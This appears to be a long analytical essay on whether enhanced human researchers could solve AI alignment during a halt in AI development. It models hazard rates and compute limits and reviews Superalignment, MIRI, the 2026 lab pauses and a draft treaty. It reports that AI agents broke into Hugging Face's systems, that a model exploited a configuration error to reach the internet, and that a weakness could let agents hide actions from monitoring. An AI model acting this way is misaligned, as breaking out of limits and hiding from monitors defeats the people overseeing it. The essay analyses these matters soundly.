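tsvibt is open about the assumptions. The hazard rate is constant, the arrival of dangerous AI doesn't depend on the enhancement programme, and without a solution disaster is certain. The researchers always succeed if they have long enough, and the model gives them about a 93% chance of finishing within 50 years of getting the method. If they have only a 50% chance of ever finding a solution that works, all the gains halve. Bringing the solution forward by a full decade may also be impossible, since money can't shorten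 childhood.

For someone with a single long-term plan, tsvibt observes, completing it one year sooner is worth as much as making a pause last one year longer. This is exactly right in this model, because either change removes one year of risk. Reducing the hazard rate from 5% to 4% throughout would raise the chance of reaching year 50 from 7.7% to 13%, about the same improvement as finishing ten years sooner. Which of these changes a given sum of money could achieve depends on politics and biotechnology, which the model doesn't include.

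### How a limit on computing power wears out

Governments could try to lower the hazard rate by limiting how much computing power, or "compute", anyone may use to train an AI system. Compute is easier to restrict than ideas because large data centres are easier to find. But researchers keep discovering how to get the same abilities from less compute, and a fixed limit stops working once a dangerous system can be trained without exceeding it.

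Suppose that training a dangerous system today would take 1,000 times the legal compute limit, and that better algorithms and data divide the required compute by *g* every year. After *t* years, the required compute is 1,000/*gᵗ* times the limit. It falls to the limit when *gᵗ* = 1,000, so the limit prevents this training for ln(1,000)/ln(*g*) years.

Estimates of *g* vary widely. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews several of them. Ho and colleagues put it at 3 in 2024, counting only pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of building a language model. Their main estimate in 2025 was 6. The Epoch article's own best guess is 10, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) got 16 or 60 from models released between 2023 and 2025, depending on the averaging method.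 Its overall estimate is about 20, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

| Yearly improvement, *g* | Where the figure comes from | Years until a 1,000-fold margin is gone |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | Hypothetical, with research mostly stopped | 26 |
| 3 | Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 6.3 |
| 6 | Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 3.9 |
| 10 | Epoch AI's best guess | 3.0 |
| 20 | MIRI's overall view | 2.3 |

None of these limits would last the 43 years in the germline example, which would require *g* to be no higher than about 1.17. At *g* = 3, starting with a limit ten times lower adds only another 2.1 years. Regulators could keep lowering the limit as algorithms improve, but after ten years at *g* = 3 it would have to be about 59,000 times lower than at the start, and eventually they would be policing ordinary computers.

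*g* may be lower under a halt, because the MIRI estimate is for "catch-up" progress, or how quickly developers reduce the compute needed to reach a level somebody has already reached. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives the example of two Qwen models released about seven and a half months apart. The later one did better with about a tenth of the training compute. Developers who are catching up can use a stronger model to produce training data for a weaker one, and they know the goal is achievable. If governments stopped AI development before anyone had built a dangerous system, nobody would have such a system to copy. Progress towards a level nobody has reached could be much slower, though it is harder to measure, because researchers have to estimate what older methods would have achieved with far more compute than anyone gave them.

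Rohin Shah, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, objected that the MIRI analysis was unreliable. One version of it gave yearly improvements ranging from about 1.15-fold to more than 19,000-fold, depending on the level of ability considered. He still agreed that 3-fold was too low for catch-up progress, and his own forecast for one level of ability implied a 13-fold improvement over the year to September 2026. Shah and MIRI disagree about the exact number, but both expect a fixed limit to stop working within a few years if research continues as it does now.

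A limit on compute might also slow the improvement of algorithms directly. Epoch AI describes experiments by Hans Gundlach and colleagues that compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design. To do equally well, the transformer needed about 6 times less compute in small training runs and 26 times less in runs 30 times larger. If much of the measured progress comes from using a few such ideas on a larger scale, people limited to small training runs would gain less from them. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* likewise reports that some improvements helped little, or even hurt performance, until someone scaled them up.

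This evidence is rather thin. The results were extrapolated to about 100,000 times more compute than the largest experiments used. Better training data probably also explains a large part of recent progress, and it may depend less on scale. Epoch AI points out that systems improved over a year in which training compute grew little. It would be optimistic to expect *g* to fall from somewhere between 3 and 20 to below 1.2 just because governments had capped the size of training runs. A halt lasting decades would also have to slow research on algorithms, which is much harder to police than data centres.

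### Whether enhancement shortens the window

The calculations so far assume that the hazard rate does not depend on the enhancement programme. But people clever enough to solve alignment are also clever enough to improve AI, an objection tsvibt has taken more seriously than most of the programme's critics have. He divides AI research roughly into "Red" and "Blue". Red research scales up ideas that already work, using large data centres and plenty of money. Blue research is the search for new ideas, which people can do with ordinary computers and conversation.

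He expects enhancement to speed up Blue research most, because difficult ideas are what hold it back. A halt that limits compute mainly restrains Red research, so Blue research, the work enhanced people would be best at, would still erode the limit. Suppose a strict halt keeps *g* down to 1.15, so that a 1,000-fold margin should last 49 years. After 28 years, when the first enhanced researchers start work, a 20-fold margin is left. If some of the enhanced people then turn to AI research, openly or in secret, and raise *g* to 1.5, that margin lasts only another seven years, and the alignment researchers needed 15.

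Red research might speed up before any enhanced person has started work. In tsvibt's list of possible harms, AI companies hurry because they fear that enhanced people will replace or stop them, and a country hurries because a rival is enhancing its citizens without sharing the method. Both could happen as soon as the programme looked likely to succeed. Rich companies would also be well placed to recruit enhanced people later. Persuading the public and negotiating rules, by contrast, depend more on patient explanation than on brilliant ideas, and most of the people to be persuaded would not be enhanced. AI research could therefore outgrow regulators' ability to contain it. A bitter political fight over enhancement might also distract them.

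Enhancement does not improve the odds if it speeds up alignment and AI research equally. Suppose that, at today's pace, alignment will take 50 more years and dangerous AI only 30. If enhancement triples the speed of both, dangerous AI still comes first. The same is true with hazard rates. Tripling the hazard rate *h* while cutting the remaining research time *T* to a third leaves *h* × *T* unchanged, so the chance of success stays the same. Enhancement improves that chance only if it speeds up alignment by more than it raises the hazard rate.

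In the 43-year example, suppose the hazard rate triples for the last 15 years because enhanced people are also working on AI. If the rate was 1% before, the chance of finishing in time falls from 65% to 48%. If it was 5%, the chance falls from 11% to 2%. These figures already include the benefit of enhancement to alignment research, because they assume the researchers will finish if the window stays open, and ordinary people might never have finished.

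tsvibt nonetheless expects enhancement to reduce the danger overall. One of his arguments is a version of Bostrom's "reversal test". If making people more intelligent would increase the risk from AI, would making them less intelligent reduce it? If not, then today's level of intelligence would have to be almost exactly the best one, which seems an unlikely coincidence. But the answer to the question isn't obviously no. A world with fewer gifted engineers would take longer to build dangerous AI, and whether it would be safer depends on how much alignment slowed down as well. Institutions might also be adapted to the intelligence that people have now, as tsvibt himself suggests in his list of harms, in which case a sudden change in either direction could make things worse.

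His more convincing argument is that good outcomes take more understanding than bad ones. Anyone with a knife can cut a patient open, but a surgeon has to know where to cut and what to do next. Making a pile of nuclear material melt down is easier than getting useful power from it. If a safe AI takes more understanding to build than a dangerous one, a shortage of good ideas holds back safety work more, and extra brainpower should help it more. He seems right about what each job requires, but his argument doesn't show which job enhanced people would choose or who would pay them.

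Enhancement might also weaken the reasons for building AI. People mostly justify the risk by pointing to cures, cheap energy and other benefits, and a world with millions more brilliant scientists could get many of those without taking that risk. tsvibt doesn't expect this effect to be very large, because many developers want money or status. It would also come after most of the window had passed. He also hopes that AI researchers would find it harder to dismiss warnings from a large group of people who were clearly smarter and better informed than they were. If enhancement is available to everyone, the majority who want dangerous research stopped become more capable along with the minority who want to do it.

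None of these effects has been quantified. An institute that trained a few hundred enhanced adults to work on alignment during a halt would probably do little to speed up AI. Open access to germline enhancement, which tsvibt thinks is fairer and more realistic, would produce far more enhanced people, and they would choose their own careers.

### Work that has to happen in order

Alignment might also gain less than AI research from the same number of additional clever people, because more of the work has to be done in sequence. In 2013 Yudkowsky asked on LessWrong, *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?*, and suspected that they do. He thought work on Friendly AI (FAI) was more mathematical and depended more on insight, whereas people could build an unfriendly AI from many separately developed pieces and make up for weak ideas with computing power. As *Economic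 growth and parallelization of work* explains the argument, safety insights have to build on one another, so a richer world that can employ more researchers at once speeds up AI more than safety.

Suppose alignment needs 50 years of work at the present pace, and 20 of those years are serial, meaning that each step has to wait for the one before. With ten times as many researchers, the other 30 years of work take 3, so the total is 23 years. Even an unlimited number of researchers could not finish in under 20. If building dangerous AI also needs 50 years of work but only 5 of them are serial, ten times as many researchers can do it in nine and a half years. The expansion therefore makes alignment about twice as fast and AI development more than five times as fast.

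If the research in the 43-year example took 23 years instead of 15, the total would become 51 years. The chance of finishing in time would fall to 60% at a hazard rate of 1%, and to 7% at 5%.

tsvibt explains why alignment might be so serial. Its new ideas often show that some approach can't work, and researchers have to know about these dead ends before they can look in the right place. He compares this to P versus NP, the unsolved question of whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose answers they can quickly check. Mathematicians have proved that whole families of strategies will never settle it, and a newcomer who hasn't learned those results will probably waste years on one of them. In AI development, on the other hand, a new training method can be combined with many existing designs at once, and developers can see immediately whether it works.

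A reply in *Is AI safety research less parallelizable than AI research?* cites an interview in which Paul Christiano appears to reject the idea that safety research is harder to divide among people than other AI research. People who work on today's AI systems can divide up much of their work, such as building tests, looking for failures and checking each other's results. How much of alignment must be done in sequence probably depends on how much of it is theory, so the problem is worst if researchers try to align superintelligence directly.

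Unlike hiring, enhancement can shorten serial work, because a cleverer researcher may finish each step sooner or see a way to skip one. If the enhanced researchers in the example also worked twice as fast, the 23 years would become eleven and a half. An emulation running at high speed could do the purely intellectual steps faster still. The serial argument is therefore strongest against producing large numbers of moderately enhanced people. tsvibt similarly says that alignment benefits most from a few extremely clever people, while AI development also makes good use of many somewhat clever ones. This counts against the germline route, because mild enhancement will almost certainly become common before extreme enhancement does.

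### The risks of waiting and the risk of building

A long window also exposes the world to dangers unrelated to AI. Bostrom distinguishes between state risks and step risks. *State vs. step risk* explains that a state risk comes from remaining in some condition and grows with time. For example, a large asteroid is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029. A step risk comes from moving to a new condition and doesn't generally depend on how long the move takes. Building superintelligence is perhaps the clearest example.

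Delay is worthwhile if it reduces the step risk by more than it adds in state risk. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) similarly concludes that delaying superintelligence tends to reduce total risk if the risk from AI is high compared with all the others combined. If other causes of extinction add up to 0.1% a year, a 43-year wait adds about 4 percentage points of extinction risk. Someone who thinks today's researchers would have a 50% chance of disaster should accept that increase in exchange for a large reduction in that chance, but someone who puts the chance at 3% should not wait, because the delay would add more risk than it could remove. Many people alive today would also die during the delay, and some of them might have lived much longer with help from superintelligence. This matters a lot to anyone who cares mainly about people who already exist.

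Bostrom thinks the state risks of a world without superintelligence are low compared with the step risk. *Superintelligence 27*, part of an online reading group on his book, reports Kenzi Amodei's doubts, which are based on the "Great Filter". Astronomers have found no sign of other civilisations, so something may stop most of them before they spread. Unaligned AI would be a poor explanation, because it could spread through space itself. This may be a reason to suspect some other danger is larger than it looks, but it is weak evidence about the next 43 years, because the obstacle could just as well lie in the distant past. For instance, life may rarely begin.

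The hazard rate in the earlier calculations describes a state risk, because the total danger grows with every year spent under a halt that somebody might break. Building superintelligence carries a step risk, which comes from the transition itself. More checking prolongs the halt, so enhanced researchers would have to decide when to stop checking their design and use it.

*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* models how long to delay deployment. Suppose the chance that a design fails shrinks by 10% of its value each year, while other causes carry a 0.1% risk of extinction each year. Waiting is worthwhile until the chance of failure falls to about 1%, when another year's reduction no longer exceeds the added risk. In general, waiting should stop when the chance of failure reaches *d*/(*d* + *k*), where *d* is the yearly risk of waiting and *k* is the rate at which the chance of failure shrinks.

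If the main risk of waiting is that somebody breaks the halt, *d* is the hazard rate. Suppose the researchers' first design has a 90% chance of failing, and that a rival's system would be as disastrous as their own failure. At a hazard rate of 1%, they should keep improving the design for about 23 years and use it when the chance of failure is down to 9%. At 5%, they should stop after about ten years and accept a 33% chance of disaster. A weak halt therefore makes the researchers less likely to finish, and gives them good reason to accept a higher risk of failure if they do. The rule assumes that they know how likely their design is to fail. A team that believes the figure is 9% when it is really 50% will stop too early, however strong the halt is.

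## The record of research deadlines and pauses in AI development

No team of enhanced researchers has worked on alignment during a halt in AI development, so nobody knows how long the research would take or how long the halt would last. But ordinary researchers have tried to solve alignment by a fixed date, and AI companies have sometimes stopped training their most capable systems.

### OpenAI's four-year deadline

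OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment*, published on 5 July 2023, announced a team that would try to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist, led the team with Jan Leike, the head of alignment. OpenAI promised the team a fifth of the computing power the company had already secured, spread over the four years. The company thought superintelligence could arrive before 2030 and admitted that it had no way to control such a system.

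The team's plan followed the staged version of the argument but did not involve enhancing human researchers. They would first build a roughly human-level AI alignment researcher, then use huge amounts of computing power to have it work on the rest of the problem. To align this first system, they would use other AI systems to help people judge its work, and study whether good behaviour carried over to tasks that nobody could judge. They would search automatically for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble inside the model. They would also deliberately train some misaligned models to see whether their tests detected them.

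Leike explained the plan in *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, a podcast interview with Daniel Filan, and gave its deadline as mid-2027. He wanted AI to take over at least 99% of the tasks in alignment research so that the same people could get perhaps 100 times as much done. Filan asked what would be left for such a system to solve, since anyone who had managed to align it would already have done much of the job. Leike replied that people could give it small, self-contained tasks that didn't require long-term goals. Its first big job would be to align a slightly better version of itself.

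Leike also said that he didn't know what the final method for aligning a superintelligence would look like, and didn't think anyone did. Nobody can add up the time for unidentified steps, so the four years were a target rather than an estimate in the usual sense. The 15 years of research in the earlier 43-year example can't have been an estimate in that sense either.

OpenAI set a demanding standard for success, requiring a solution to come with evidence and arguments that would convince machine learning and AI safety researchers. Carlsmith's definition of solving alignment doesn't require the people who solve it to convince anyone else.

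### How Superalignment ended

The team lasted a little over ten months. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team with almost four-fifths of its schedule remaining. Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that the company moved the remaining staff, about 25 people, to other work. According to Quartz, OpenAI said its other research groups would absorb the team's projects.

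The team had published some research by then, including a December 2023 paper on experiments in which a weaker AI model supervised a stronger one. The paper is relevant to the plan because people overseeing a superintelligence would also be the weaker party. But it was an early step, and the team never delivered the automated researcher.

Half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn it never got close to the promised computing power and OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. One said nobody had explained how the company would calculate the 20%. It could have meant 5% a year, or very little until a large allocation in the fourth year. Most said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to remove Sam Altman as chief executive and Altman returned within days. Sutskever then stopped taking part in the team's work, which left it without anyone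 influential enough to argue for more chips. Another source said the shortage had existed from the start.

These sources were anonymous, and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. But Leike said much the same publicly after he resigned, writing that his team had been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied that safety work had to keep growing with the stakes, and that they favoured careful testing of the models they were developing. A Lawfare commentary concluded that OpenAI no longer took catastrophic risk seriously. The evidence does not establish this, because a company can take a risk seriously and still give its chips to something more urgent or profitable.

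None of these accounts describes researchers who spent their four years on the problem and found it too hard, so the failure is weak evidence of how difficult alignment is. It does show that a research schedule depends on continued funding, and the germline example would need funders willing to support it for 43 years.

During a halt, alignment researchers would no longer compete with giant training runs for chips, but they would still compete with paying customers. Governments might also lose interest in a danger that had not materialised for 20 years.

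The shortage of chips also weakens one of Leike's reasons for optimism. He told Filan that automation should help alignment more than the rest of AI research because alignment has far fewer people. If 100 people work on alignment and 1,000 on making AI more capable, adding 1,000 equally good automated researchers to each group makes the alignment group 11 times as large and doubles the other. But both groups would then need similar amounts of computing power, and the Superalignment team couldn't get a fifth of the company's.

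The original deadline falls in mid-2027, and several companies are still trying to automate alignment research.

### MIRI's longer attempt

MIRI has worked on alignment for much longer, without a deadline. It turned to the problem around 2003, but from about 2006 to 2012 it focused on building communities interested in clear thinking and the risk of extinction. Alignment research was its main activity from 2013 to 2020. This research began with the theory of agents, including work on how an agent could trust its successors, and in 2017 MIRI moved to research that involved more engineering. Soares wrote that this later programme had largely failed, meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work.

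At the end of 2024, MIRI said that alignment research, its own and everyone else's, had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster". Soares and Yudkowsky go further and conclude that humanity should leave the problem to smarter people.

Two decades of failure would be strong evidence for this conclusion if many people had spent them working on the central problem. Research was MIRI's main activity for only about eight years, and the whole organisation spent between $5.4 million and $7.7 million a year from 2019 to 2023. MIRI also thinks most other alignment researchers have worked on questions that miss the main difficulties, or have assumed those difficulties away. If so, few people have tried to solve the central problem. No dedicated training programme for alignment researchers has lasted as long as a university degree.

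Whether research is moving "too slowly" also depends on the deadline. In an autumn 2023 poll of MIRI's researchers, the median answer was that AGI would arrive in nine years. Someone who expected it in 60 years might have found the same progress acceptable. MIRI's record is therefore better evidence for its call for more time than for the claim that ordinary people could never succeed. Lisa Thiergart, a member of MIRI's staff, disagreed with putting policy and communications ahead of research, although she mainly wanted research that would help regulators.

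### The pauses of 2026

At the beginning of 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions the company takes as its models become more capable, included a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic dropped that pledge in February. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is understandable for a company in a race, but the pledge mattered most when rivals were close.

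OpenAI paused first, after its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test in July. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it intended to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August. In August, M.G. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the situation to a caution flag in motor racing, when drivers slow down and nobody may overtake. He added that AI companies had no formal agreement to do the same.

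In September, an OpenAI research model exploited a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI paused training and internal use of its most capable models. It resumed on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. They found previously unknown flaws in software and errors in OpenAI's own services, which allowed them to move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed these flaws, tightened its network restrictions and improved its monitoring. Such repairs make it harder for a misaligned agent to get out, but they don't correct the misalignment.

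Outsiders could not easily tell whether the repairs were good enough. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported OpenAI's announcement on 23 October, three weeks after training had restarted. A day earlier, the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research had described weaknesses they found in OpenAI's internal systems during a review earlier that year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness that affected the safeguards on its live systems, but METR and Redwood had not verified this.

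*Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November that the company had put off pre-training its next model until at least January. The delay, which no incident had prompted, was to last at least six weeks while Anthropic improved the model's alignment and the security protecting it from theft. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), dozens of engineers had already moved from making models more capable to safety and security work, and more than 100 other employees were following. Smaller experiments continued, and Amodei acknowledged that they would make up for some of the lost time. He said Anthropic would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied by January.

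Anthropic also introduced a 14-day wait before a new frontier model may help build its successors. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) reports that Amodei himself recommends 60 to 90 days, and attributes the difference to competition and pressure from investors. Anthropic had sold shares to the public for the first time only days before the announcement. Still, the company delayed an important training run nine months after dropping its pledge. It showed restraint without a binding promise, though it was free to decide how long the delay would last.

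### What the US government has been willing to do

Amodei now wants Congress to make some restraint compulsory because he doubts that every company will comply otherwise. According to UA.News, his proposed law would require companies to assess a model's risks both before training it and before releasing it. Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test models, and a regulator could block the release of a dangerous one. Altman and Brockman responded within hours by proposing flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become. Because these limits would be flexible, they might change whenever a company found them inconvenient, whereas a strict limit could amount to a halt.

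The government has shown little interest in stopping AI development. The Associated Press reported in *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026) that in late September President Trump still opposed slowing it. On 29 September, he and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary. Siegler mentions a White House plan to vet the most capable models before companies release them widely. That could keep a dangerous model from the public, but the company would already have built it, and for MIRI's purposes the restriction has to come before training.

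Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that the United States and China would set up a channel for AI incidents and hold further discussions. This could be a first step towards an agreement to limit AI, though neither government has promised to stop anything.

### Weeks, years and decades

In September, Amodei argued in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) for slowing AI development to gain "an extra year or two". The table compares that request and the 2026 pauses with the 43 years in the germline example.

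| Restraint | What it covers | Length | Share of 43 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning for models intended for release | 2 weeks | 0.09% |
| OpenAI, September | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days | 0.07% |
| Anthropic, from November | Pre-training of its next model | At least 6 weeks | 0.27% |
| Amodei's request | Progress at the frontier | 1–2 years | 2–5% |

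A six-week pause would have done almost nothing for slow enhancement methods, even if it had stopped all dangerous work everywhere. At a hazard rate of 5% a year, it would raise the chance of a 43-year window from 11.0% to 11.1%. Two years without any risk would raise it to 12.2%. The actual pauses helped less than these figures imply, because each company's rivals could carry on.

Amodei thinks companies can build AI safely with the right precautions, and a year or two could be very valuable if they are close to knowing how. He is not seeking that time for enhanced researchers. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He puts their usual lead over Chinese models at no more than 6 to 12 months. By that estimate, the United States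 could not slow down alone for two years and stay ahead.

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project disagrees with Dario Amodei about how much time alignment needs. Lifland and his colleagues don't believe that anyone is a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even with AI speeding up the research. They want AI companies to pause as soon as possible while the United States tries to negotiate an international slowdown lasting many years. If China refused, they would want development to resume as slowly as possible without falling behind. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

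The 2026 pauses were voluntary and lasted a few weeks, so they are weak evidence either for or against the feasibility of a halt lasting decades. They show that a leading company can stop its most valuable work without collapsing, and will sometimes do so before an accident forces it to. But the companies intended these pauses to be short, so we can't infer from their lengths when a longer one would have broken down. We also haven't seen governments try to enforce a halt on companies that wanted to continue.

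### A draft agreement for a long halt

The most detailed proposal for a halt that might last long enough is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), from MIRI's Technical Governance Team. It sets out a treaty that the United States and China would lead and other countries would join. The paper argues that both powers must take part. It estimates that an American pause might last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries, without enforcement elsewhere, might last a couple of years before somebody else did.

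The draft would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval, and inspectors could monitor them and order a stop. A separate limit of 10²³ FLOP would apply to post-training, the further training that developers give an existing model. People could keep using existing models. By 2025, developers had trained about 30 models, starting with GPT-4, with more than 10²⁵ FLOP each, over ten times the 10²⁴ limit.

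To enforce this, governments would have to find the chips. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost roughly $500,000 in 2025, would have to move their chips to a monitored site. A rough calculation shows why the limit is so low. If each H100 does about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a secret cluster of 16 would reach the monitoring threshold in 18 days and the banned level in about five years. A cluster of 1,600 would reach the banned level in 18 days.

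Inspectors would at first rely on physical access to the monitored sites, because nobody has yet developed tamper-resistant chips that can reliably report their own use. Intelligence agencies would look for hidden chips by tracking sales records and electricity use, and informants could report violations confidentially. Either country could request an inspection of a suspicious site at short notice. Monitoring is easier because a few companies make most of the advanced chips and the machines that produce them.

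The draft also restricts research, because better algorithms would otherwise gradually make the limits on computing power less effective. The restrictions cover work on methods that make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, on more efficient AI chips, and on ways to spread training across many locations. Self-driving cars, medical diagnosis and other narrow uses would remain legal. Scher and colleagues think governments could enforce the restrictions because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research. Officials could interview them and check that approved training runs used no new methods.

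Widespread enhancement would make that harder, because officials would have to watch a much larger group while the enhanced alignment researchers were at work.

Countries that broke the rules would face diplomatic pressure and sanctions. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), members could, as a last resort, use narrowly targeted cyberattacks or military force against a site developing superintelligence. This is alarming, but a treaty that could not stop a determined violator would not provide decades of delay. The draft treaty lets existing AI chips stay in use, so a country that openly withdrew could try to build superintelligence quickly. Scher and colleagues say that dismantling the chips and their supply chain might delay such a country by a decade or more, but they chose to allow the chips to preserve the benefits of existing AI.

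### How the halt would end

The draft sets no end date for the halt. Scher and colleagues say it would last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous, "potentially decades". Before lifting it, governments might require a strong field of alignment research with years of success, agreement among experts that its methods work, and controls against misuse. They say a five-year halt might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough. They reject the idea that automated alignment research makes a long halt unnecessary, because early AIs doing this research might themselves be misaligned or unable to solve the problem quickly.

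The treaty's members would review it every three years, and any country could leave with 12 months' notice. Over 43 years there would be 14 reviews. If there were a 95% chance that both leading powers stayed in after each review, the treaty would have about a 49% chance of lasting all 43 years. For a 90% chance of lasting, the chance at each review would have to be above 99%. These probabilities are invented, and support might strengthen as the treaty became normal, or weaken if nothing terrible happened and people began to resent giving up better AI.

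A long ban could also slow the alignment research it was meant to make time for. *Automation and Its Discontents*, by Aksel Sterri and Peder Skjelbred, considers a ban that workers' movements win because they fear losing their jobs to AI. Such movements might also distrust alignment research, since its success would allow companies to build the systems that replace them. Or they might learn to distinguish it from research that makes AI more capable, in which case alignment could keep improving while AI capabilities stayed frozen. MIRI's draft allows exceptions for safety work, but researchers who wanted to experiment on more capable models would probably find those exceptions restrictive.

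Scher and colleagues admit that governments don't yet have the will to adopt the treaty, and they repeated this when the paper appeared in conference proceedings in July 2026. They suggest reaching it in stages. The United States and China would first track their own chips and share limited information, then set up secure communication channels and tell each other about large training runs. Only later would they negotiate limits. The new channel for AI incidents resembles one of these early steps. Lifland and his colleagues include the draft among the deals they would like the two countries to negotiate, so the idea has support outside MIRI.

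### The recombinant DNA moratorium

Scientists have stopped dangerous research voluntarily before. In 1974, Paul Berg and colleagues published *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, a letter in *Science* about new methods for joining DNA from different organisms. They asked biologists everywhere to put off certain experiments, including ones that might give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or add genes from cancer-causing viruses. Biologists largely complied. In February 1975, they met at Asilomar in California and replaced most of the moratorium with safety rules that required stricter precautions for more dangerous experiments. The US National Institutes of Health issued formal guidelines the following year.

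The moratorium succeeded, and at about seven months it lasted longer than any AI pause so far. But the biologists were a small community who relied heavily on public funding, and no company stood to lose billions of dollars. They could also continue safely by using weakened bacteria that would struggle to survive outside the laboratory, starting with the least dangerous experiments, and relaxing the rules as they learned more. Alignment researchers have no agreed equivalent of a weakened bacterium, because a system too weak to be dangerous may not have the faults they most need to study.

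The moratorium also relied on trust. At the time, the Soviet Union was secretly expanding a biological weapons programme that would use the new genetic methods, and the scientists who met at Asilomar had no way to detect it. An AI halt that relied on the good faith of researchers and companies would have the same weakness. Inspectors would be more likely to find a large data centre than a hidden biology laboratory, but that advantage would shrink as dangerous AI came to need fewer chips.

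## Experiments in which AI systems do alignment research

Governments may never agree to hold AI back for as long as it takes to raise and train a generation of enhanced researchers. AI systems could do alignment research much sooner, and some already do. Experiments with these systems are a first test of the staged version of the argument, which needs an early AI system to continue the work. They might also show that enhancement is unnecessary because ordinary people can solve alignment by supervising AI researchers.

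### Carlsmith's three routes

Carlsmith compares three ways to reach an aligned superintelligence. Ordinary humans could do all the research themselves. They could instead build an alignment MVP first, the expert-level AI researcher of the staged version, and finish the job with its help. Or they could leave the work to enhanced humans. Carlsmith used to judge how hard alignment was by asking how hard it would be for ordinary humans working alone, but now thinks this was the wrong question. An alignment MVP should be much easier to build than an aligned superintelligence, and once it exists, people can run many fast copies of it. Likewise, few AI developers imagine designing a superintelligence without help from earlier AI systems.

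Building an alignment MVP is not enough to reach the hand-off, and Carlsmith thinks human checking could still matter even with systems considerably better than human experts. Checking need not slow the work down much, because the AI could continue while people reviewed its results and stepped in when needed, as long as they caught problems in time. Until the hand-off, how much people can safely leave to AI depends on how good the checkers are, so smarter checkers could be valuable even if AI did nearly all of the research.

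Carlsmith treats enhanced humans mainly as a fallback, because relying on them would require people to hold AI back for longer. If people could hold it back for a very long time, he thinks enhanced humans might be preferable to AI systems as alignment researchers, depending on the details.

In a footnote, he argues that anyone who favours enhancement because they think even an alignment MVP couldn't solve alignment has to explain why enhanced humans would do better.

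One possible explanation is that more expert-level work isn't enough. If alignment needs an idea that no current expert would ever have, a million copies of an expert won't find it, but someone well beyond expert level might. This is reasonable, but an alignment MVP can also be better than the best humans, so a defender of enhancement must also claim that people couldn't safely use an AI as capable as the enhanced researchers would be.

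The case for enhancement is stronger when it comes to trust. Carlsmith distinguishes between evaluating a piece of work and evaluating the process that produced it. Someone who can't follow a string theory textbook may still rely on it after learning who wrote it. People often have good evidence that a human colleague is honestly trying to do good work, but they have much less evidence of this kind about AI systems. Enhanced humans could therefore succeed where equally capable AI researchers failed, because others would have better reasons to believe them. This argument is weaker for large enhancements, and it would lose most of its force if researchers learned to tell what an AI's motives are.

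### MIRI's objection

MIRI answers Carlsmith's challenge by denying that an AI doing alignment research could be both useful and safe. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It* that an AI that surpasses the best humans would be too dangerous, and that a merely human-level AI couldn't solve alignment and would admit this if it were honest. On this view, people would have to solve alignment before they could trust an AI to solve it.

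Yudkowsky thinks the subject of alignment adds to the danger of using AI systems as researchers. In remarks that Carlsmith quotes, he says an AI that does alignment research has to understand AI design, human psychology, game theory and computer security, and think in detail about how AI could go wrong, all of which would also help it escape control. An AI that worked on human enhancement would mainly need to understand biology, though Yudkowsky thinks a very smart biology AI is likely to be fatal too. Carlsmith accepts that alignment covers more dangerous subjects than most sciences, but notes that AI systems trained on internet text have already encountered these subjects. Keeping the systems ignorant of them would require very different training.

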